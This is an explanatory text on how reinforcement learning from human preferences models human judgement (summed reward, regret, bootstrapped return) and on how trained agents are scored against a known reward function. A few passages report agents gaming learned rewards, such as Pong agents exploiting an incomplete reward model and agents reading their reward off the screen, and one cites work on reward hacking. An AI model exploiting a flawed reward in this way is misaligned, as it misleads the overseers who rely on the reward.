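Knox and colleagues compare two clips of a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to hit the wall, but the clip ends before the impact, so its summed reward is 0. In the other, the car starts out close to a crash but escapes with a scrape, which has a negative reward. The first clip has the higher summed reward, but the researchers suspect that their readers will prefer the second.

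They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how much expected return the agent's actions give up compared with optimal actions. Let V\*(s) be the expected return from state s onwards if the agent acts as well as possible. If every action has a certain outcome, a step from s to s′ with reward r has a regret of

V\*(s) − [r + V\*(s′)].

The first term is what the agent could still have earned before the step. The bracket is what it earned from the step plus what it can still earn afterwards. An optimal action leaves the two equal, so its regret is 0. Over a whole segment, the values of the intermediate states cancel:

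regret(σ) = V\*(first state) − [R(σ) + V\*(last state)].

Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −1. The first car starts in safety, with a value of 0, receives no reward during the clip, and ends in a state worth −100, so the clip's regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second car starts in a state where a scrape is the best possible result, so the value is −1. It receives −1 for the scrape and ends in safety, so the regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0.

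Regret can also compare table-wiping clips that begin with different amounts of dirt. Suppose each wipe earns 2 and an evening lasts ten steps. One clip shows the first four steps of an evening that begins with ten dirty patches. The robot wipes three patches and pauses once, earning 6 while the value falls from 20 to 12, so the regret is 20 − (6 + 12) = 2. Another clip shows the last four steps of an evening, with one patch left. The robot wipes it and pauses three times, so the regret is 2 − (2 + 0) = 0. Summed reward favours the first clip by 6 to 2, but regret favours the second because the robot could not have earned more in it.

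When outcomes are random, the formula above gives the agent credit for luck. Knox and colleagues remove the luck by using Q\*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of a step becomes V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a). For example, suppose the robot can only idle, which earns 0, or use its fast routine, which averages −0.1 per step. Idling is then optimal. Three lucky steps of the fast routine earn 6 but have a regret of 0.3, while three idle steps have no regret. People will prefer the idle clip if they judge the decisions and the lucky clip if they judge the results. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, depending on their training and on how an experimenter asks.

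The regret model of choice replaces summed reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with negative regret. It assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour, which is less likely in a field they know little about. It makes the same predictions as the summed-reward model if the outcomes of actions are deterministic and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task.

### The delivery study

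To test the two models, Knox and colleagues used a task with a known reward function. They taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to drive a delivery van around a grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the episode. Each move had a reward of −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. A coin added 1, and a roadblock subtracted 1. The instructions gave these rewards as dollar amounts and described the goal as the best financial result for the van.

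The subjects practised on small maps that taught one or two rules at a time, then drove two episodes on the 10 × 10 map used for the comparisons. Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded "can't tell" answers and removed anyone who did badly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's situation improved more between the first and last states, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. The researchers used each model to predict people's answers from the rewards they had been taught, fitting only the scale. The average cross-entropy loss on held-out answers was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret.

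Regret predicted the choices better than summed reward, but neither model predicted them well. Regret's loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the actual answer a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. The remaining uncertainty could come from careless answers, differences between subjects, or considerations that neither model includes.

With about 180 answers or more, the reward functions learned under either model always led to near-optimal policies. With about 18 to 90 answers, those learned under the regret model did so more often.

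Some features of the study put the regret model at a disadvantage. The model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, but the map made the best route hard to find, though bad driving was easy to spot. The researchers also collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the summed-reward model learn. Without that batch, the summed-reward model's policies were worse than choosing actions at random.

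The study covers only one map and one set of payoffs, which the subjects learned before comparing any clips. This allowed the researchers to calculate the summed reward and regret of every clip. But someone who judges whether a robot has cleaned a table well isn't given a set of payoffs, and the study cannot show how such a person combines her own goals.

### Regret is also a sum of rewards

The optimal advantage of an action is

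A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s).

A\* is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other. The regret of a segment is the sum of −A\* over its steps, so the segment with less regret has the greater sum of A\*. If the observation shows the full state, A\* is a reward function under the 2017 definition, and it generates the preferences of anyone who always prefers less regret.

During an evening that begins with ten dirty patches, A\* gives 0 for a wipe and −2 for a pause, which wastes a chance to wipe. It gives −7 for a broken cup, which combines −5 for the breakage with −2 for the missed wipe. At a clean table, a pause gets 0 and a broken cup −5. The delivery study therefore compared two reward functions, r and A\*, and found that A\* predicted people's answers better. It did not test whether another reward function for single steps would fit better than A\*, or whether people's preferences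 come from any such function.

An experimenter who scored policies by A\* instead of r would still rank them correctly. To see why, let J(π) be the expected return of policy π, and suppose every episode ends in a state with no further reward. For any state and action, A\* equals the average of r + V\*(s′) − V\*(s). Adding these terms over an episode cancels all the values except the first, so

average total of A\* under π = J(π) − average of V\*(s₀),

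where s₀ is the starting state. The last term is the expected return of the best policy. It is the same for every π, so subtracting it does not change the ranking.

This is a case of the performance difference lemma, which *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* takes from Kakade and Langford (2002). Under the lemma, the difference in expected return between two policies equals the average total of one policy's advantages along the other's path. For example, the careful policy wipes six patches and pauses four times, for a return of 12 and a total A\* of −8. The hasty policy has an expected return of 6.5 and an average total A\* of −13.5. Each A\* total is 20 lower than the corresponding return because the best policy's return is 20.

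The proof only works if the policies start from the same states. If the careful robot faces ten dirty patches and another robot faces one, which it wipes, the second robot has the higher total A\* (0 against −8) but the lower return (2 against 12).

The environment must also stay the same, because A\* depends on where each action leads. Suppose a robot stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a table with three dirty patches, and the right door leads to a clean table. Opening a door earns nothing, and the robot then has three steps at the table, enough to wipe all three patches for a total reward of 6. A\* is therefore 0 for opening the left door and −6 for opening the right. If the robot moves to a flat with the rooms swapped, the old A\* still gives −6 to opening the right door and wiping three patches, and 0 to opening the left door and standing idle at the clean table.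 The task's reward function gives these plans 6 and 0, and it ranks plans correctly in either flat.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) notes that if people judge by regret and a researcher fits the summed-reward model to their answers, the learned reward approximates A\*, but maximising it still gives an equivalent optimal policy. This holds only in the original environment and, if episodes vary in length, only if the additive constant is right. The learned reward is also a misleading description of people's goals, since it penalises opening the right-hand door, which nobody minds in itself.

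### When people expect the wrong future

People can judge by regret only if they know what the best possible behaviour would achieve. Marklund and Van Roy drop this requirement. Their bootstrapped return, R(σ) + V(last state), uses the person's own estimate V of the reward still to come, even if that estimate is wrong.

In their treasure example, the shorter clip, A, takes the robot to the left on a grid. Someone who believes moving left leads to a dead end prefers the longer clip, B, even though it has a lower summed reward. But someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, prefers A because it brings the robot closer to the treasure.

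Suppose the grid does not wrap around but the person thinks it does. A learning algorithm that is given the true map, and is built on the assumption that the person judges by advantage, will infer a large reward at the left edge because nothing else explains her choice. It will then send the robot there. An algorithm that uses bootstrapped return can fit the same choice with a high value estimate V at the left edge and leave r unchanged. Marklund and Van Roy describe this as separating the person's goals from her beliefs. For example, a person may prefer chess games in which the opponent loses a queen only because she expects this to lead to a win, so the reward function should reward only the win.

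Their Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which the separation works. One axiom requires that some reward function expresses the person's preferences between lotteries over endless trajectories. The other requires that she has some belief, possibly mistaken, about how the future unfolds, and that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the lottery she expects to follow it. Under this belief, how often each state occurs in the long run must not depend on the starting state. If both axioms hold, some pair of functions r and V has a bootstrapped return that matches her comparisons, and any r from such a pair expresses her preferences between lotteries. The theorem assumes comparisons between clips of every length, including clips of unequal length. The model also covers a person who judges by summed reward, because V can be 0 everywhere.

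Bootstrapped return is generally not a sum over steps if the clips start in different states. Suppose one clip shows the robot walking from the table to the cupboard and back, and another shows it walking from the cupboard to the table and back. Both clips contain the same two steps, so they tie under every reward function. But the first clip has the higher bootstrapped return because it ends at the table, where the robot is closer to useful work. No reward function can generate that preference under the two-way reading, unless the observation also records where the robot has been. The two clips have equal regret because each ends where it began.

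*SP3O* (August 2026) presents a method for learning from segments that need not start in the same state, and it uses a similar score. The score adds up the segment's discounted rewards and ends with an estimate of the expected return from the last step if the agent keeps following its current policy. The paper argues that a person may not know the best policy but can guess how the agent they are watching will continue.

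### Beliefs about the agent's abilities

People's expectations may also depend on how competent they think the agent is. "A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF" gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road well away from it. Someone who expects perfect driving prefers the short road, and someone who expects mistakes prefers the long one. In the paper's model, people judge each action by its advantage under the policy they believe the agent will follow, which may not be optimal.

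The researchers tested this with videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched a car that obeyed the traffic laws and overtook safely, another a car that drifted across lanes and crashed, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos of legal driving, each with one faster and one more cautious drive. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group. People who had seen the crashing car favoured the cautious drives more than those who had seen the competent car (p = 0.015).

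The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crashing car is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have given the more cautious answers. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis included only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. The study is good evidence that a short video can influence comparisons, but it does not show how large the influence would be on ordinary answers.

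If people misjudge the agent's skill and compare its behaviour by the advantage under the policy they imagine, a reward function still generates their preferences, because that advantage is a number for each step. The performance difference lemma holds for any reference policy, so the mistake would not matter if an algorithm learned these numbers exactly and maximised their total over whole episodes in the same environment. It does harm when an algorithm treats the numbers as optimal advantages and picks the action with the highest number in each state. For example, the best action when a clumsy driver takes over afterwards may be a poor one for a skilled driver.

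The paper tests an algorithm of this type with simulated answers in a small grid world with cliffs. When the agent acted at random on half of its steps, the average return was −7.36 if the answers were simulated assuming that level of randomness and −8.45 if they were simulated assuming none. But when the agent acted at random 10% of the time, the correct assumption gave a lower return, 1.47 compared with 3.11 when assuming no randomness.

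Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply regret to written reasoning. They argue that people who judge an unfinished solution imagine how it will continue and compare it with what the writer could have done instead. They define regret as the best achievable value at a point in the text, minus the expected value if the model takes its next reasoning step and then continues as usual. They report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning benchmarks and datasets of human preferences. Better training results are only indirect evidence about how people choose, and the psychological research the paper cites concerns judgement in general.

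The existence of a reward function is also less informative for language models. The state at each reasoning step is everything written so far, so it includes a full record of the past. As with the robot that remembers everything, this means that for any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many texts, some reward function fits it.

### Training people to answer by a model

If people do not judge by the quantity an algorithm assumes, a researcher can try to change how they judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this in the delivery task without changing the payoffs people were taught. They displayed each clip's summed reward or regret next to it, taught people to calculate one of these quantities, or changed the wording of the question. They then compared how well the intended model predicted these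 people's answers with how well it predicted a control group's.

| Change | Intended model | People (changed group / control) | Shift towards the intended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score displayed next to each clip | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Significant |
| Score displayed next to each clip | Regret | 43 / 42 | Significant |
| Training in the same task | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Significant |
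| Training in the same task | Regret | 10 / 10 | Significant |
| Training in one task, comparisons in another | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Significant |
| Training in one task, comparisons in another | Regret | 10 / 10 | None |
| New question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Significant but small |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significant |

The control group for the new questions saw "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgement by summed reward, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgement by regret. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only the events in the clip, which is closer to the question about immediate outcomes.

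Training in regret did not carry over to a new task, in which people compared the paths of a spaceship. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning new rules tired people out, and these participants reported more difficulty concentrating than those trained in summed reward. There was also less room for improvement, because regret already fitted the untrained group's answers better than summed reward fitted the answers of people trained to use it. The untrained group's result agrees with the original delivery study, although the groups were small and everyone again learned the payoffs in advance.

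A further test added tunnels that moved the van to another tunnel at random, so a good outcome could come from luck rather than a good decision. The researchers tried to get one group to judge by the change in expected return, which includes luck, by asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The question did not significantly shift preferences towards this model, but it did significantly shift them towards regret. The question about decision-making had no significant effect here either.

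In the original delivery task, people trained to judge by summed reward followed that model more closely than the control group did, but the reward functions learned from their answers performed worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits on what summed-reward comparisons can identify. People also may not have one fixed way of comparing clips, since their answers changed with the question even though the payoffs stayed the same. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite other experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train a system.

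### The order of good and bad moments

Regret and advantage are still sums over steps. A preference for a particular order of events is harder to express as a sum. Psychologists have studied such preferences in people's judgements of their own experiences.

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) proposed a theory of the total value of an experience that extends over time. It distinguishes instant utility, how good or bad a moment feels as it happens, from remembered utility, a person's later judgement of the whole episode. In the theory, the value of an episode is the sum of its instant utility over time, suitably scaled. This requires separability (one moment's contribution does not depend on the others) and time neutrality (a moment counts the same whenever it happens). These assumptions correspond to the axioms that lead from preferences over trajectories to an undiscounted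 sum of rewards.

Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, raises philosophical problems with both assumptions. *Back to Kahneman* makes a more practical objection. Researchers can only add up episodes that include everything relevant to how they feel and do not depend on what comes before or after, and such episodes may be rare. A clip from the middle of a robot's run would usually fail this test because, for example, whether a tilted cup matters depends on whether it falls after the clip ends.

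People choosing between explicit sequences often don't value them as the sum of their parts. *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1993) reports results that contradict both separability and the assumption that people want good outcomes as soon as possible. Loewenstein and Prelec's *Negative Time Preference* describes a steadily worsening series as close to the least attractive pattern for most people. In a 1991 study by Loewenstein and Sicherman, 83% of respondents preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000.

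If both salaries consist of the same five payments, they have the same step counts, so every undiscounted reward function gives them the same total. Under the two-way reading, no reward function generates the preferences of someone who prefers the rising salary. The literal definition allows this preference. She would contradict that definition for a particular reward function only if she liked improvement enough to prefer an option with lower summed reward.

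People do not always prefer sequences that improve. *Better is worse, worse is better* reports a small classroom survey that offered either 200 yuan in 26 weeks and 300 yuan in 52 weeks, or the same two payments in reverse order. An overwhelming majority chose to receive the larger payment first. This also contradicts an undiscounted sum, which is the same for both orders, but ordinary discounting explains it. Preferring a rising salary requires weights that increase over time, like those of the simulated "myopic" teacher. No set of weights can represent someone's preferences if the value of one event depends on which other events are in the sequence.

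*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports a well-known experiment on how people remember an episode. In a short trial, people held one hand in painfully cold water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant, but less so for most people. When they later chose which trial to repeat, a significant majority chose the long one, even though it contained all the pain of the short trial and some more. A common explanation is that people judge an episode mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to its length.

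The definition does not cover this choice because the two trials differ in length, but we can make them equal by adding 30 seconds of comfort to the short one. If the person still prefers the long trial, she ranks 60 seconds of cold and 30 of milder cold above 60 seconds of cold and 30 of comfort. This choice alone does not rule out a reward function, because she might like mild cold more than comfort. But suppose she also prefers 90 seconds of comfort to 60 seconds of comfort and 30 of mild cold. Together, the two preferred episodes contain 60 seconds of cold, 30 of mild cold and 90 of comfort, and so do the two rejected ones. By the pooled-counts condition, no reward function generates both preferences.

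Participants did not compare the padded episodes. Someone who saw the comfortable half-minute as part of the short trial might judge the trial by that ending and prefer it. The contradiction therefore depends on an assumption about choices that nobody observed.

These findings concern people's own pay and pain, so they are indirect evidence about how people judge robots. People are also less likely to misremember a clip of one or two seconds than a trial of a minute or more, and they can watch the clip again. Memory errors are likely to matter more when people compare whole episodes, but a preference for sequences that end well could also affect how they compare short clips.

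### Several people with different reward functions

Even if a reward function generates each person's preferences, there may be none that generates the preferences of the group. Suppose three people share the robot and give its steps these rewards:

| | Wipe | Rinse | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cleo | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Ana and Cleo prefer a wipe to a rinse, Ana and Ben prefer a rinse to an idle step, and Ben and Cleo prefer an idle step to a wipe. The majority's preferences are circular, so no reward function generates them under the two-way reading. The same is true for longer clips that repeat one kind of step. If the three people answer equally often, a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to all their answers gives the three steps equal rewards, so it predicts an even split for every pair, although each vote is two to one.

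If one person supplies more of the data, the fitted model moves towards that person's view. Suppose Ana gives more than a third of the answers, the other two share the rest equally, and nobody makes mistakes. The fitted rewards then rank the steps as Ana does, even if most of the answers come from the others. Lin and Brown prove a general result of this kind. The learned ranking is exactly one person's if their share of the data is greater than (n − 1)/(N + n), where n is the number of trajectories and N is the smallest number that the person ranks strictly between any two trajectories on which people disagree. For the three steps here, N is 0 and the threshold is two thirds, but Ana's case shows that a smaller share can be enough.

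In one simulation, some users wanted a running robot to stay at a speed of 0 and others wanted a speed of 5. The first group supplied ten times as much data, and the learned reward function gave too much reward to the behaviour that group preferred.

Disagreement between people distorts the learned reward function less on matters that they all consider important enough. Lin and Brown model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty K for unsafe steps. If K is more than twice the trajectory length multiplied by the size of the largest personal reward or penalty, everyone prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. For three-step clips with personal rewards between −2 and 2, a shared penalty for a broken cup must therefore be more than 12 to meet this condition. With unlimited data, the learned reward function then ranks every clip without a broken cup above every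 clip with one, even though Ana, Ben and Cleo disagree about everything else.

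## Evaluating an agent when the reward function is known

Suppose an experimenter has trained a table-cleaning robot from its owner's comparisons and wants to know how well the training worked. Christiano and colleagues argue that if a known reward function generates her preferences, the experimenter can score the robot by the total reward it collects under that function. The argument has three premises:

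- A reward function r generates the person's preferences.
- The experimenter knows r.
- The agent is supposed to behave in ways that the person prefers.

If a reward function r generates a person's preferences, an agent that behaves as the person prefers should collect a high total reward under r. An experimenter who knows r can calculate that total, which should ideally be nearly as high as the total for an agent that learned from r directly.

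The argument works only under the two-way reading of "generates". Under the literal definition, a constant reward function generates everyone's preferences, but it gives every agent the same score over episodes of equal length.

### How the test works

Christiano and colleagues hide the reward function r from the agent. During training, the agent receives only the rewards that the reward model r̂ predicts, and the researchers use r separately to score its behaviour.

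The reward model r̂ could not provide the score, because the agent learns to maximise r̂ and may score well under it even where r̂ is wrong. In Pong, for example, some agents avoided losing points without trying to score, because their reward model had captured only part of the game's reward. This failure was visible in the true score.

The researchers compare agents trained on the reward r by ordinary reinforcement learning, on comparisons from the synthetic oracle, and on comparisons from people. The oracle adds up r over each clip and picks the clip with the greater sum. The performance gap between ordinary reinforcement learning and training on the oracle's comparisons shows how much is lost by replacing rewards with a limited number of comparisons, and the gap between training on the oracle's comparisons and on people's shows the effect of human judgement.

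A program can supply preferences immediately and at almost no cost, so the researchers could also repeat their runs and test variants of the method. The 2017 method trains several reward models and collects preferences on the pairs of clips where their predictions disagree most. In some tasks, a variant that chose pairs at random worked better.

Hiding r is not enough if the agent can infer the goal from the environment. In the standard versions of some robot tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over. If the learned rewards are mostly positive, the agent collects more reward in longer episodes, so it learns to stay upright even if no comparison has included a fall. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed these endings and added to r a penalty for falling, which the agent had to learn from comparisons. When all episodes have the same length, adding a constant to the learned reward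 also doesn't change which policy is best.

In the Atari games, the researchers stopped telling the agent when it had lost a life or a game had ended. In every game except Pong, the oracle's reward function gave a penalty instead. They also covered the on-screen score with a black patch, since the agent could have read its reward there. For the same reason, they hid the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

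Removing the torque penalties from the robot tasks also made it more plausible that r generates people's preferences, since people cannot see torques in a clip.

### A normalised score

A return of 12 means little without something to compare it with. Lee and colleagues divide the average return of the agent trained from comparisons by the average return of an agent trained on the true reward:

normalised return = J(agent trained from comparisons) / J(agent trained on r).

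Suppose an evening has ten steps, and a wipe earns 2, an idle step 0 and a broken cup −5. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these rewards produces a robot that wipes nine patches and pauses once, for a return of 18. The careful policy wipes six patches and pauses four times, for a return of 12, so its normalised return is 12/18, or 0.67.

This ratio depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 5 to the reward for every step raises each return by 50 and doesn't change any comparison between policies, but it raises the careful policy's score to 62/68, or 0.91. If returns are negative, the ratio can be higher for a worse agent. If the agent trained on r has a return of −2, an agent with a return of −4 gets a score of 2.

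Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use a scale with two fixed points. A reference policy, such as an existing way of doing the task, scores 0, and the agent trained on r scores 1:

scaled return = [J(agent) − J(reference)] / [J(agent trained on r) − J(reference)].

An added constant cancels out of both differences if all episodes have the same length, and a change of scale cancels in the division. If the reference robot wipes three patches and pauses for the rest of the evening, the scores are:

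| Policy | Return | Ratio | Ratio after adding 5 per step | Scaled return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on r | 18 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful | 12 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Hasty | 6.5 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Reference | 6 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0 |

The scaled return depends on the reference policy. If the reference were a robot that always idles, the careful policy would score 0.67 instead of 0.50.

Scores on both scales can exceed 1, because ordinary reinforcement learning may not find the best policy. A robot that wiped ten patches would have a return of 20 and a normalised return of 1.11.

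### The 2017 results

Christiano and colleagues published learning curves instead of a table of final scores, and they describe the gaps between the curves in words. Their eight robot tasks included running, hopping, reaching for a target and balancing a pole. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then averaged 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. One of the researchers judged two of the tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short.

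With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, although training was less stable and the results varied more. Human comparisons were usually only slightly less effective than synthetic ones. Depending on the task, each human comparison was as useful as between half and one synthetic comparison.

With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agents did slightly better on average than those trained on the true reward. The oracle compares behaviour using only r, so the advantage cannot come from better information about the goal. The researchers suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it gives positive rewards to any behaviour that usually leads to high reward. For example, r might reward the table-cleaning robot only when it wipes a patch, while the reward model also rewards it for moving the cloth towards one.

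The seven Atari games were harder. The synthetic oracle gave these results compared with ordinary reinforcement learning:

| Game | Result with synthetic comparisons |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close, with only 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Close in the end, but slower to learn |
| SpaceInvaders, Breakout | Never equal, but much better than at the start |
| Enduro | Hard to learn, as it also was for ordinary reinforcement learning |

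Contractors made 5,500 comparisons for each game after playing it for five minutes. On most games, their comparisons worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones, which is 40% fewer. The researchers suggest the human comparisons were sometimes less effective because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another, or worked at an uneven pace, which would concentrate their answers on a narrow range of the agent's behaviour.

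The synthetic and ordinary results are averages of five runs for each robot task and three for each Atari game. The human results come from one run per task. Training on learned rewards varies more from run to run, so a small gap between people and the oracle on one task could be due to chance, and the pattern across fifteen tasks is better evidence than any single curve.

The results for ordinary reinforcement learning are also not an upper limit. In the Atari games, the researchers followed the usual practice of limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 during training. For the table-cleaning robot, this would turn rewards of 2, 0 and −5 into 1, 0 and −1. The fast routine, which wipes with probability 0.7 and otherwise breaks a cup, would then average 0.4 per step instead of −0.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning would therefore train the robot to use the fast routine rather than stand idle,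 although idling has the higher true return.

### Whether r generates people's preferences

The synthetic oracle generates its preferences from r, so a low score must come from the training, for example from too few comparisons or a policy that learned badly. With human judges, it is only an assumption that the preferences come from r, and a low score could also mean that the judges wanted something other than what r rewards. Three of the 2017 tasks show how people's comparisons can differ from r.

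In the Ant task, a four-legged robot has to move to the right. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to look first at whether the robot was upright, then at how high its centre was, and to use speed only to break ties. The task's reward function also had a bonus for staying upright, but it did not give this absolute priority. Suppose the reward per step is the robot's speed, plus 1 if it is upright. A robot that stands still earns 1 per step, and one that has fallen over and slides along at a speed of 2 earns 2. The sliding robot earns more, but contractors following the instructions would prefer the standing one, so r does not generate their preferences even under the literal definition.

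Yet the agent trained on their comparisons scored significantly higher under r than agents trained on the oracle's. The researchers think the emphasis on standing upright helped the agent learn to move. An agent can thus score high under r even when r does not generate the preferences it learned from, so a high score does not show that the assumption was true.

In Enduro, a driving game, the agent has to pass other cars. An agent that drives at random rarely passes any, so ordinary reinforcement learning has little reward to learn from. The contractors tended to prefer any clip in which the agent made progress towards passing a car. If the agent passes no cars in either of two clips, the clips tie under a reward for passing, so the literal definition allows a person to prefer the one in which the agent is catching up, but the two-way reading does not. An agent trained on these comparisons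 did better than one trained with the researchers' ordinary learning algorithm, and about as well as one trained with DQN, another standard algorithm.

In Qbert, the player must change the colour of blocks without jumping off the side or running into enemies. The agent trained on human comparisons never completed the first level, although an agent trained on synthetic comparisons eventually came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that short clips of this game are confusing. If so, the contractors may have wanted exactly what the game rewards even though their answers did not reflect it.

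### What it means to know the reward function

An experimenter who knows r could train an agent on it directly, without comparisons. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their method is useful in practice when nobody has a reward function. Researchers therefore evaluate the method quantitatively on tasks with a known reward function, hoping it will work as well on tasks without one.

Evaluating an agent with a hidden reward function is more convincing if that function is as hard to learn as what people want from a clean table. The reward functions in the robot tasks were easier to learn. They are quadratic formulas of quantities such as position and speed, and the researchers note that a simpler reward model would have been enough to learn them. The Atari tasks are a stronger test because the reward model had to work from pictures of the screen.

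The experimenter also has to know more about r than which clip in each pair has the higher reward, because two reward functions can order every pair of short clips the same way and still rank policies differently.

### From short clips to whole episodes and averages

The contractors compared clips shorter than two seconds, but the scores cover whole episodes. Even if r generates a person's preferences between short clips, she may not prefer the episode with the greater total reward.

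The owner who puts cups first is an example, because the rewards of 2, 0 and −5 generate her preferences between three-step clips but not between longer ones. Over an evening, she prefers the careful robot, which earns 12, to a robot that wipes nine patches, breaks one cup and earns 13.

For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues made the judgements even more local by telling contractors to ignore how the agent had reached its situation, including any difference in lives left or level reached. This suits a reward function that adds up rewards from separate steps, but it means the comparisons did not test whether a person would judge a whole game by its total reward.

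The score is also an average over many episodes, so using it assumes that r reflects how the person weighs risks. In Muslimani and colleagues' self-driving car example, the rewards favour a policy that crashes on one trip in ten over staying parked, but the researchers expect that most people would rather stay parked. If the reward for a crash were −100 instead of −50, the policy's expected return would fall from 4 to −1, and staying parked would score higher. Comparisons of completed trips would not show which of the two rewards to use.

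### Simulated judges since 2017

Experiments with a perfect oracle do not show how well a method works when people make mistakes. In 2021, Lee and colleagues addressed this with simulated teachers that answer from r but make particular kinds of mistakes, skip some queries, or answer that the two options are equal. The experimenter still knows r and scores the agent by it.

The researchers tested two learning methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO is the 2017 method with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. In PEBBLE, the agent first explores on its own so that the early comparisons cover more varied behaviour. PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards for all past experience whenever the reward model changes. The researchers ran each combination ten times and averaged the middle half of the scores. For the robot arm, they used the success rate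 instead of the return.

PEBBLE did better in most of the tasks. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from correct answers, but they often did badly with a teacher that reversed 10% of its answers or one whose choices followed the Bradley-Terry model. On the four-legged robot, a teacher that declared near-ties or skipped some queries was more useful than the perfect one. This may be because the perfect teacher always prefers one clip, even when the two are almost equally good. Answers that agree with r on every pair are therefore not always the most useful for training.

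Lee and colleagues varied one kind of error at a time and did not claim that any of their teachers matched a real person. Scoring every agent by r also requires a decision about what counts as an error. If a teacher presses the wrong key, r is still a fair measure of the teacher's preferences. But the "myopic" teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip. A person might do this because she forgets the beginning, which is an error, or because she cares more about how things end, in which case the undiscounted total is the wrong score.

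Simulated judges also need a rule for which clip is better. The delivery study by Knox and colleagues suggested that summed reward is a poor model of how people judge short clips, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted their simulated judges to compare clips by regret. They could not calculate regret because their tasks, which included giving insulin to a simulated diabetes patient and controlling cars on a highway, had too many possible states and actions.

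Instead, they had the program compare whole trajectories. It still added up rewards, whereas a judge who looks at the change in expected return also counts the values of the first and last states. In their tasks, the trajectories being compared began in the same state and ended in the same state, so these values cancelled out and both methods gave the same answers. The disadvantage is that an answer about a whole trajectory does not show which of its steps made it better or worse, and a trajectory in the insulin task has 5,760 steps.

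The experiments also show why a known reward function is useful during training. Some methods reached a good score and then lost it as they received more comparisons. An experimenter who knows r can see this happen and keep the best version of the agent. Without r, it would be hard to tell when to stop training.

### Measuring how well a reward function matches a person

An experimenter can also check whether r matches the person's preferences before using it as a score. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is designed for this and compares a reward function's ranking of trajectories with a person's.

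In Muslimani and colleagues' 2025 study, practitioners chose between reward functions for a small grid world where an agent has to find food and water. They picked the better one 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. However, the "expert" whose preferences they were supposed to match was a program that ranked 12 trajectories by the task's own measure of success. The study shows that the coefficient helps people match a known score, but it did not test whether that score reflected what anyone wanted.

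In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used human judgements. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips of a simulated spacecraft landing, and 11 practitioners then adjusted eight weights in a reward function to match that researcher's preferences. Six saw the coefficient after every adjustment, while the other five saw only the total reward of each clip. Agents trained on the first group's reward functions touched down on the landing pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the second group's. The difference was significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were small and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points.

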